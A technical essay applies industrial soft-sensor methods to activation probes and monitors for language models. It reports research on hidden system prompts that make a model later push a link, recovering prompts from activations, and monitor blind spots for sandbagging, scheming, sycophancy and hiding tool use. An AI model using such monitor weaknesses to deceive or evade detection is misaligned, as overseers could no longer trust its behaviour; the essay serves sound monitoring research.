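Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, made what they believe is the first analysis of whether language models are observable. (The "feelings" of the title are sequences of activations that the output doesn't reveal, and the researchers stress that they are not claiming sentience.)

A language model can be treated as a system whose state is its context window, the last c tokens. At each step, the oldest token drops out and the newest one enters. The network turns the window into a vector of activations, and a rule then turns this vector into the next token. The observer sees only the tokens the model writes.

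Their first theorem is about the current state. If both the network and the rule are deterministic, an observer who has seen t tokens knows the last t entries of the window. After c tokens, the observer knows the whole window, because it then contains only text the observer has seen the model write. An observer who also knows the starting prompt knows the state from the beginning. The window determines the activations, so an observer who knows the window and has a copy of the model can recompute them.

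The second theorem covers models that feed a vector back to themselves, Ky for some matrix K and activations y, instead of a chosen word. For some of these models, the output determines neither the starting state nor the current one. The researchers prove this by constructing a model whose states never leave a region where the output is constant, so every starting prompt produces the same output. The theorem shows that the guarantee can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. It matters for any design in which a model reasons in vectors that it never converts to words.

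Ordinary chatbots break the first theorem's conditions in a simpler way, because they usually have a system prompt that the user can't see. Liu and colleagues added a hidden slot to the window and tested different contents. The slot held a single token in one version and an average of ten random tokens, which corresponds to no word, in another. In a third, it held a blend of the most likely words from the previous step, and the user did not know how many words were blended.

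The researchers ran GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B on sentences from a collection of film reviews, always choosing the most likely next token, and compared up to 100 tokens of output. They then looked for the largest group of hidden settings that gave identical text.

| Hidden from the user | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One-token system prompt | 35% | 20% |
| Vector matching no token | 70% | 15% |
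| Number of words in the stored blend | about 80% | about 30% |

With the one-token prompt, about a third of the sequences of activations in GPT-2 produced the same words. When the researchers used a user prompt optimised to expose differences, the largest group of sequences with identical output in GPT-2 shrank to 1 per cent. A hidden prompt stays in the context window for the whole conversation, so it doesn't fade like the disturbance in the column. The researchers also built hidden prompts that had no visible effect at first. When asked whether large language models are dangerous, LLaMA-2-7B with such a prompt began its answer exactly as it did without one, but then told the user to visit a link.

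These results apply to the user, whereas the operator knows the system prompt and can record the activations. In the experiments, nearly every hidden setting produced its own sequence of activations, so the cases that no reader could tell apart from the text had different activations. In a related result, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the activations could decode which of two events causes the other when the model's Yes or No answer from the same run failed to express it.

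The percentages also depend on how much text the observer sees. Always choosing the most likely token discards the probabilities of all the others. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove that, under mild conditions, a hidden system prompt is the only one that fits the model's full distribution of answers over many queries. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a particular animal, had it continue 10,000 number sequences, and searched for the system prompt that best explained the numbers. Their method named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven standard methods never did. It needs a copy of the model and a lot of output, which a user with a single conversation doesn't have.

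### An observer who sees the activations

For an observer of activations, the corresponding question is whether two different prompts can produce the same vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this almost never happens in an idealised model. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

First, the researchers treat the distance between two different prompts' activation vectors at the last token as a function of the model's weights. The parts of a transformer are smooth enough that this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Second, they rule out the first possibility by finding weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore miss the thin set with probability one.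 Third, they show that a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it onto a thin set, so training doesn't make the two vectors identical. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

They also compared the vectors for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six real models and found no collisions. The smallest distance in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.

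Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt from the activations at one layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that vector. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The method tolerates noise only up to half the distance between the closest candidates, so, as with x₂, recovery depends on how far apart the alternatives are. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of such attacks on the last layer, recommends treating that layer's activations as no less sensitive than the original text.

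Later work has qualified the result. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that the proof assumes weights with unlimited precision, whereas real training rounds and clips numbers. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, 16-bit and 8-bit activations produced no collisions, but 4-bit activations produced some, mostly in the deepest layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none at 4 bits, but they had rounded the weights instead. Von Strauss also found that, in the hardest cases, changing a token tends to move the vector less when the prompt is longer. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) had already shown that, under certain conditions, the vectors for two long prompts can become too close for the computer's number format to distinguish.

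A real model can't be injective on all long prompts, because there are more of them than possible vectors. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this at a length of about 3,900 tokens. Some of these prompts must share a vector, though they may all be meaningless text that nobody would type. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) derives a general limit of this kind. A monitor that reads the activations at every token can receive far more information than one vector can hold.

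Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". For properties that depend only on the text, this is right apart from the limits just described. But it is little help in developing a monitor, because the operator already has the text, which contains the same information. Any scheme that turns different prompts into different lists of numbers is injective, including encryption.

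### What a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the case of encryption. In standard information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it is nearly worthless. They therefore measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use, such as all linear probes:

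usable information = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here Y is the label and X is the activations. The loss for one example is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to the correct label. H(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach when given X, and H(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. If half the exchanges are harmful, the best predictor without activations gives each label a probability of 50 per cent, for a loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.3 bits, the activations contain 0.7 bits of information about the label that linear probes can use.

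A linear probe can fail to recover a property that the activations fully determine. Suppose two activations, a and b, are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and an exchange is harmful when a and b differ. Together, a and b determine the label exactly. A linear probe computes the score w₁a + w₂b + c, which averages c over the two harmful cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and also over the two harmless ones, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). No choice of weights can therefore score both harmful cases above both harmless ones, and the usable information for linear probes is zero.

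If a later layer computes the product ab and stores it as a single activation, a linear probe on that layer can separate the cases perfectly. Under standard information theory, processing can't add information, but it can make information usable, and Xu and colleagues see the layers of a neural network as doing this. A developer can therefore learn little about the next layer from a probe that fails on the current one.

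*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a version that measures how much information X adds beyond another variable. For a deception monitor, that variable could be a simple check for phrases such as "I do not know". If a probe adds nothing beyond the phrase check, it is probably detecting those phrases rather than deception.

### Control tasks

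A flexible probe, by contrast, may succeed because of what the probe itself has learned rather than anything the language model has worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a representation loses no information about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Activations meet that condition if they are injective, as Nikolaou and colleagues argue.

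Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe could learn by itself. Their probes read activations from ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary, so "cat" had the same label in every sentence. These labels follow no pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

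| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three were almost equally good at the real task, but the second could memorise nearly everything. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have given higher accuracy only because it made individual words easier to recognise.

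The method assumes that success with random labels comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.5 per cent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it would be the least selective method tested, but other experiments in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

Memorising matters less to the operator of a monitor than to a researcher studying what a model represents, because the operator only needs the monitor to be accurate on new exchanges. But a probe that can memorise words can also memorise topics, and it may then fail when the topics change. Developers can design controls for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that might have been relying only on how far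 along a chain of reasoning each activation vector came from. One of its controls shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes trained on the real labels beat their counterparts trained on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position couldn't explain their success. A developer could similarly shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless" within each topic. A probe that did no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones would be relying only on the topic.

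### Removing what the probe reads

Neither held-out accuracy nor selectivity shows whether the model itself uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. The simplest intervention deletes the component of the activations that lies along the probe's weights w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), w·h is 4 and w·w is 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). This subtraction makes w·h′ equal 0 for any h, so the probe gives every text the same score. The rest of the network continues from h′. Researchers who introduced this approach in 2021 as "amnesic probing" found that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the model depends on the information.

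Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied such tests to a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer True or False incorrectly. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Deleting the probe's direction changed the model's answer on 18 per cent of the statements, so the model does use this direction, but most of its answers stayed the same.

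They then split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. Deleting the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed about 7 per cent of the answers. Deleting 16 that ranked high on both alignment with the probe and estimated influence on the answer changed 12 per cent, and deleting 16 random ones changed less than 1 per cent. The changes didn't make the model more honest. In one run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from True to False, regardless of whether the statement was true.

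The effects on the probe's score are more worrying if the probe is used as a monitor. In the same experiments, features that were important to the probe but ranked low for the model shifted the score by 24 per cent on average and seldom changed the answer. The shared features changed the answer more often but shifted the score by only 5 per cent. An input could therefore change the monitor's reading without affecting the model's behaviour, or change the behaviour with little effect on the reading. The study covers one model, one layer and one kind of instructed lie, so it's unclear how common this is.

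A badly fitted probe may read something the model doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) fitted a probe to 8,000 examples from Llama-2-7B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries, without penalizing large weights. The probe fitted the examples better than any alternative, but changing the activations along its direction had no effect on the model. The activations also varied very little in that direction, so the probe relied on large weights to magnify tiny differences, as the formula 90y(0) − 100y(1) does. The probe's loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on examples it had not seen. A probe with a suitable penalty on large weights had a similar loss on both sets of examples (0.27 and 0.28), and changing the activations along its direction did affect the model.

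Interventions can mislead too. Deleting a direction may change nothing because the model holds the same information elsewhere, or change a lot because the deletion damaged something unrelated. Adding a direction can produce activations that match no real input, so the model's reaction to them may not show how it behaves in normal use. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) used SIPIT to search for prompts that would produce activations pushed along a chosen direction. The search failed at the first token for every model and prompt tested.

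It's also debatable whether a monitor needs to read something that the model uses. Thermometers on the trays of a column don't control purity, but a soft sensor can estimate purity well from their readings as long as temperature and purity keep moving together. In a successful jailbreak, whatever the activations encode about harm has failed to produce a refusal. Deleting that information might not change the model's behavior, but the monitor should still detect it. The case for a causal test is stronger when the monitor is looking for deception by the model. If the model needs certain information to deceive, it can't easily deceive without that information appearing in its activations, whereas a feature that merely accompanied deception in the training examples could be missing the next time.

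### What a failed or successful probe shows

When a probe fails, its developer knows only that this type of probe, trained on these labels and this layer, did not find the property. The model may still contain the information. One lie probe in the previous section failed on denials of hazardous knowledge, but another did well on them.

When a linear probe fails, developers can narrow down the cause. If the same text can carry different labels, no probe that sees only that text's activations can separate them. If a more flexible probe succeeds on new examples, the property is present in a form that a linear probe can't use. If a linear probe succeeds at another layer, only the choice of layer was wrong. If the same procedure can't recover a property known to be present, such as the language of the prompt, the fault is probably in the procedure. If none of these checks explains the failure,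 that is some evidence that the property is absent or very hard to recover. It isn't evidence that the model is honest, because the examples may not have included the kind of deception the model would use.

If a probe succeeds on new examples, the activations predict the labels for inputs like those. If the probe is also selective, it is unlikely to have succeeded simply by memorising. If deleting the probe's direction from the activations changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, the model uses at least part of what the probe reads. Even then, the probe may be reading something that only accompanied the target property in the examples.

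## Fitting the probe and marking the range in which it holds

Soft sensors and probes both have to be fitted to many inputs that move together, using few examples with a known answer. Mejdell and Skogestad had to fit 82 coefficients from only 32 simulated runs. Activation vectors are much longer than a list of tray temperatures. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) gives their typical length as 3,000 to 8,000 entries in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A developer might have 4,000 activations per text but only 1,000 labelled texts.

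### Weight vectors that fit equally well

Put the activations of the labelled texts into a table H with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns, and leave out the constant b for simplicity. To give the texts a chosen list of scores s, the weights w must satisfy

Hw = s

This is 1,000 equations in 4,000 unknowns. If w is a solution and v is any vector for which Hv = 0, then w + v is also a solution, and these vectors v form a space of at least 3,000 dimensions. Each v is perpendicular to every training activation, so the training data cannot determine how much of v to include in the probe. If no row of H is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists for every s, so the probe could fit even 1,000 random labels perfectly.

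The data barely cover other directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that its data from Llama-3.3-70B had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

As a small example, suppose a column has two thermometers, and whenever the first rises by 1 degree, the second rises by 0.9 and the quantity y rises by 2. Any weights with w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 2 then fit the data exactly, but different choices can give very different estimates of y when a thermometer goes wrong.

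| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Error if thermometer 1 reads 0.1 too high | Error if thermometer 2 reads 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| (1.10, 0.99) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| (2, 0) | 0.20 | 0 |
| (5, −3.33) | 0.50 | −0.33 |

### Ridge, lasso and PLS

Ridge regression and lasso choose among the solutions by penalising large weights. They minimise

Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + λΣ|wⱼ|^q

where q is 2 for ridge and 1 for lasso. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers usually pick it by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating with a different part held back. For a probe with yes-or-no labels, developers replace the squared error with a logistic loss. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, minimises

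−(1/N)Σ log p(yᵢ) + α‖w‖²

where p(yᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example i.

With a very small λ, ridge gives the shortest weight vector that fits, which for the thermometers is (1.10, 0.99). This vector has no component along v, because removing such a component shortens w without changing the fit. Ridge also shrinks weights most in directions that the data barely cover. For squared error, it multiplies the unpenalised weight along each principal direction of the data by d/(d + λ), where d is the sum of the squared training values in that direction. If λ is 1, a direction with d = 100 keeps 99 per cent of its weight and one with d = 0.01 keeps about 1 per cent.

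Lasso tends to select one input from a group that moves together and give the others zero weight. Here the weights are (2, 0), so the estimate doesn't depend on the second thermometer and is twice as sensitive to the first.

Partial least squares (PLS), the method Mejdell and Skogestad used, compresses the inputs before fitting. It looks for the direction c, of length 1, that maximises

corr(y, Xc)² × var(Xc)

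where X is the table of inputs. A direction scores well if it follows the target and also varies a lot in the data. PLS then finds further directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and regresses y on the first few. For the two thermometers, one direction is enough and gives the same weights as ridge.

PLS is the usual choice in plants. *Data-Based Process Monitoring, Process Control, and Quality Improvement* (Kano and Nakagawa, 2007) cites an investigation at Mitsubishi Chemical in which most soft sensors used it. It isn't always the most accurate. *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (Urhan and Alakent, 2019) compared PLS with lasso and with the relevance vector machine, a Bayesian method that also sets most weights to zero, on data from five industrial plants and a simulated reactor. When each model was fitted once, lasso and the relevance vector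 machine beat PLS if the inputs included many past readings. When the models were repeatedly refitted to new data, the two methods reduced error by up to about 5 to 10 per cent compared with the best PLS result. The relevance vector machine was occasionally unstable, and PLS beat it when each refit used only a few recent readings. Urhan and Alakent recommend lasso, though they did not test ridge, and they advise giving lasso most of the available measurements instead of selecting some by hand.

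These differences are small and may not carry over to activations. A concept in a language model is often spread over many activations, which favours ridge. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) uses the ridge penalty on raw activations and the lasso penalty on sparse autoencoder features, since only a few of those features should matter for any one concept.

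Tyagi and Heimersheim also studied a more extreme shortage of labels, with 1 to 10 examples of misbehaviour (positives) and plenty of normal behaviour. Training on all the normal examples, rather than on equal numbers of both kinds, raised the mean AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam detection and by 0.055 on the MASK honesty benchmark. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. Adding one spam message written by a language model for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding 10 or 20 for each real one made the probes worse, possibly because they learned the style of the generated text. They fixed λ in advance, because cross-validation would have used up some of the few positives.

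### A well-covered direction can still be wrong

Ridge and PLS both favour directions in which the training data vary a lot. This protects a probe against noise, but the probe can still learn a feature that merely accompanied the target property in the training data.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a penalised linear probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC on a sandbagging dataset was only 0.61. A probe trained on the sandbagging data reached 0.87, even when it was restricted to the 100 directions in which the role-playing data varied most. Those directions therefore contained the information needed to detect sandbagging, but the first probe had combined them badly.

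They then used sandbagging labels to select about 14 of the 100 directions, while still fitting the weights on role-playing data alone. This raised the AUROC to 0.83. Selecting the same number of directions by highest variance worked far less well. A developer preparing for an unknown kind of deception has no such labels, so Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each direction and judge whether it would generalise. The 19 directions it chose raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on an insider-trading dataset, but only to 0.66 on sandbagging. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) similarly restricts probes to the main directions in which a model's activations differ between personas, and also reports better results on unfamiliar datasets.

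### Comparing two probes

Two probes for the same property can have very different weights. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes on different subsets of the same data. The average cosine between their weight vectors was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

A low cosine doesn't mean that the probes disagree. The thermometer weights (2, 0) and (0, 2.22) are perpendicular, but they give the same estimate as long as the thermometers move together. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test data:

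w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

The weighted measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same data. In a comparison of probes trained on one dataset with probes trained on another, it explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well the first group did on the second dataset, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 per cent. However, the measure can't forecast a failure, because one of the two probes has to be trained on labels from the new dataset.

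Weights also differ because a probe uses some activations only to cancel noise. Suppose one activation contains a signal plus noise and another contains the same noise alone. The best weights are (1, −1), although harmful and harmless texts differ only in the first activation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights of 150 probes with the pattern of activations that separated their two classes. The median cosine was 0.30 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the two class averages, which was also more stable than the weights. The difference of averages is therefore a better guide than w to what distinguishes harmful texts. The cancelling also works only while the two activations continue to share their noise.

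### Choosing a layer

Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that nobody knows in advance which layer is best for a given property. Kramár and colleagues used a middle layer of Gemini. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B after comparing layers by training probes on one type of truth, such as facts about the world, and testing them on others, such as logic or fiction. This test is more demanding than measuring accuracy on held-out examples of the same type, where their probes all scored above 0.95.

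Rozenfeld and colleagues combined several adjacent layers, which they also chose by experiment. Their probes had an average true-positive rate of 95.5 per cent on the outputs of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and 82.3 per cent on the outputs of the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately. But combining layers makes the shortage of labels worse, because a probe on ten layers of 4,000 activations has 40,000 weights to fit.

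Choosing a layer is a form of fitting. If a developer tries 80 layers on a small test set and picks the one that scores highest, part of that score will be due to luck, so the final test needs examples that weren't used to choose the layer.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

Neural networks have dominated research on soft sensors since the mid-1990s, while plants have mostly used partial least squares (PLS), a linear method. Kano and Nakagawa explain that a plant operates within a certain range to make its product, and a linear model often works well within that range. Chatbot inputs don't stay within a narrow range, which is a reason to expect nonlinear models to help more in probes than they do in plants.

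Kramár and colleagues' tests on requests for help with cyberattacks seem at first to confirm this. Their attention probes pass each token's activations through a small neural network and learn how much weight to give each token.

| Classifier | Weighted test error | Short attacks missed | False alarms on harmless security questions | Attacks in very long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 13.7% | 11.4% | 99.1% |
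| Attention probe | 3.53% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 2.64% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 2.04% | 8.6% | 14.1% | 6.1% |

On short prompts, the linear probe is only a few points worse than the others. It fails on very long prompts because averaging token scores dilutes a brief attack. The ordinary attention probe also fails on these prompts. Much of the difference in total error therefore comes from how the probes pool token scores rather than from the linear formula.

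A drawback of nonlinear probes is that their fit depends on random starting weights, whereas a linear probe with a ridge penalty has a single best solution. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starts and kept the one that did best on validation data. Compared with a typical start, this lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points. Replacing the averaged linear probe with the best design lowered the error by 3.9 points.

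Rozenfeld and colleagues also object to linear directions, but because a single direction compresses everything that makes up a concept into one number. A detector trained on a broad category can then react to the wrong part of it, as in their example of a hate-speech detector that flags harmless discussions of ethnic cultures. They instead train a classifier to recognise narrower elements and combine these with explicit rules. Their phishing rule fires if the model is creating content and that content tells someone to click, grant access or give personal information. Such a rule is nonlinear, but an auditor can still see which elements triggered it.

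### T² and SPE

The geometry that leaves w undetermined also shows when this matters. Let ĥ be the part of a new activation vector h that lies within the space spanned by the training activations. Two weight vectors that fit the training data equally well, w and w + v, give h scores that differ by

v·h = v·(h − ĥ)

If h lies entirely within the training space, the two scores are the same. The further h lies outside that space, the more the score can depend on an arbitrary choice of w.

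Engineers measure this distance with the squared prediction error, SPE, which some papers call Q. They describe the training data by R main directions and reconstruct each new reading from its position along them. A second statistic, Hotelling's T², measures how unusual that position is. Kano and Nakagawa give the formulas

T² = Σ tᵣ² / σᵣ²

SPE = Σ (xₚ − x̂ₚ)²

where tᵣ is the reading's position along direction r, σᵣ² is the variance of the training data in that direction, and x̂ₚ is the reconstructed value of input p. A high T² means that the inputs are moving together as usual but further than usual, so a relation that was nearly linear in the training data may no longer hold. A high SPE means that the inputs have stopped moving together in the usual way.

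Suppose two neighbouring thermometers normally warm and cool by the same amount. The main direction is (1, 1)/√2, and the variance of the training data is 4 along it and 0.04 across it. The formulas then become

T² = (x₁ + x₂)² / 8

SPE = (x₁ − x₂)² / 2

with both readings expressed as deviations from their averages. If the data are normally distributed, 99 per cent of ordinary readings have a T² below 6.6, and 99 per cent have an SPE below 0.27.

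| Readings (x₁, x₂) | T² | SPE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.1, 1.9) | 2 | 0.02 | Within both limits |
| (6, 6) | 18 | 0 | T² too high |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | SPE too high |
| (5, 3) | 8 | 2 | Both too high |

A separate alarm on each thermometer would miss (1, −1), because both readings are well within their own normal ranges.

### The ethylene fractionator at Oita

The Japanese company Showa Denko used these statistics at its plant in Oita, where a pair of columns separates ethylene from ethane. Too much ethane spoils the product, but removing more than necessary costs money, so the plant must run near the limit. *Integration of Product Quality Estimation and Operating Condition Monitoring for Efficient Operation* (Kamohara, Takinami and colleagues, 2003) describes a soft sensor for the ethane concentration and a second system that tests whether the soft sensor is valid.

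The soft sensor uses 17 process variables at 20 points in time, from 275 minutes ago to the present. PLS reduces these 340 inputs to 20 directions, and the validity monitor calculates T² and SPE from the same directions. The engineers fitted the model to three months of data, leaving out abnormal operation and faulty instruments. They set the limits to cover 99 per cent of normal readings, which gave 200 for T² and 100 for SPE. A statistical table that assumes 20 independent, normally distributed directions would give a T² limit of only about 38, which would probably have raised many false alarms.

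Kamohara and colleagues then ran both systems on data from three other periods, about three months in total. The soft sensor's relative error stayed below 10 per cent except during about 100 hours when something went wrong and the operators changed the operating conditions considerably. In those hours the estimates became badly wrong, and both T² and SPE rose far above their limits. Under the engineers' rule, neither operators nor the control system should use an estimate that the monitor flags as invalid.

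The last period showed that unusual inputs don't always make the estimate wrong. The plant had installed a better control system and was running closer to its optimum. T² was clearly higher than in the first period, but the errors stayed small.

The engineers also used the validity monitor to check the gas chromatograph that supplied the reference measurements. When the chromatograph and the soft sensor disagreed, the engineers' rule was to attribute the error to the chromatograph under normal conditions and to the soft sensor under abnormal ones. By analogy, when a probe and a label disagree on an ordinary-looking exchange, a developer could recheck the label first.

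### Range checks on activations

The usual check on activations is the Mahalanobis distance. Its square is

d² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

where μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the training activations. This equals T² with every direction kept, so it also counts deviations that would otherwise go into SPE. For the readings (1, −1), d² is 2/0.04 = 50. With 4,000 activations and 1,000 examples, Σ has no inverse, so the developer has to drop the empty directions or add a small amount to every variance. Variation in the overall length of the vectors can also weaken the check. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that scaling all vectors to the same length improved detection in image classifiers.

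In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the distance alongside a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They kept seven kinds of failure out of the guard model's training data. They added a multiple of the distance to its score, so an unusual conversation was more likely to raise an alarm, whereas operators in a plant disregard an estimate that is out of range. The table shows the share of failures caught by a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, with a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations.

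| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lying about missing tools or failed calls | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The average detection rate over all eight test sets, one of which contained familiar kinds of harm, rose from 38.8 to 44.8 per cent. However, the combined monitor also flagged 98.4 per cent of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, none of which the guard model had flagged. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data that defined the normal range cut this to 7.6 per cent without lowering the average detection rate. False alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs are thus easy to fix once someone notices them, but each new language or format may cause many before then.

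Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly for people with certain names and to use a faulty rule of thumb for others. They fitted detectors to easy questions answered correctly, then tested whether the detectors could tell when a model was using the faulty rule on harder questions. The Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, but results varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the mean over all detectors was 0.93 for addition and 0.49, about chance, for questions about city populations. Using another activation-based detector as a backup would help little, because the detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets.

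Neither experiment measured how well a range check predicts a probe's errors. Feng and colleagues worked with a fine-tuned guard model, and Johnston and colleagues looked for unusual behaviour by the language model itself. A developer could test the check by labelling a sample of new traffic and comparing the probe's error rates inside and outside the limits. If the rates were similar, the check would be a poor guide to the probe's reliability.

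### Changes inside the range

*Soft Sensor* (Funatsu, 2016) distinguishes three ways in which a soft sensor degrades: the inputs shift, the output shifts while the inputs stay the same, or the slope of the relation between them changes. T² and SPE can detect only a shift in the inputs. Suppose a soft sensor has learned y = 2x, and ageing catalyst changes the true relation to y = 3x. At x = 1, the estimate is 2 and the true value is 3, but x is still in its usual range, so neither statistic flags the change. Under the rule at Oita, the disagreement would then count as a fault in the chromatograph, although the soft sensor was wrong.

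Conversely, knowing that the inputs have shifted isn't enough to determine the effect on accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about machine-learning models in general.

In language models, the relation can reverse. Ying and colleagues paired true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and counted the true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it usually ranked them the wrong way round. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Training on more varied data can therefore help if the developer has thought of the relevant variation.

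A new kind of failure can also produce activations that look familiar. In the largest guard model that Feng and colleagues examined, activations from familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Those from sycophantic replies fell along the same line, and adding the Mahalanobis distance helped less with them than with failures further away. The researchers suggest that a model's internal representations can merge cases whose differences didn't matter in training.

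A probe can also raise false alarms on inputs within its range. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in one test set. These prompts probably resemble the harmful training examples, and if so, a range check would pass them. T² and SPE use only the inputs, so finding such errors requires new labels.

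## Combining readings over time

A thermometer on a column gives a reading every minute, and a probe gives a score for every token. Combining several readings can reveal what noise obscures in a single one, but the best way to combine them depends on how the target property changes between readings. A Kalman filter includes an explicit model of that change. Several common ways of pooling token scores are also Kalman filters, although their developers seldom state how they assume the property changes.

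### The predict and update steps

Suppose an engineer wants to follow a single quantity, such as the level of an impurity. The filter stores an estimate m and a variance P, which is the square of the estimate's typical error. Before each reading it makes a prediction:

m⁻ = am

P⁻ = a²P + Q

Here a describes how the quantity normally changes between readings, and Q, the process noise, is the variance of the changes that nobody can predict. When a reading y arrives with error variance R, the filter updates the prediction:

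K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

m = m⁻ + K(y − m⁻)

P = (1 − K)P⁻

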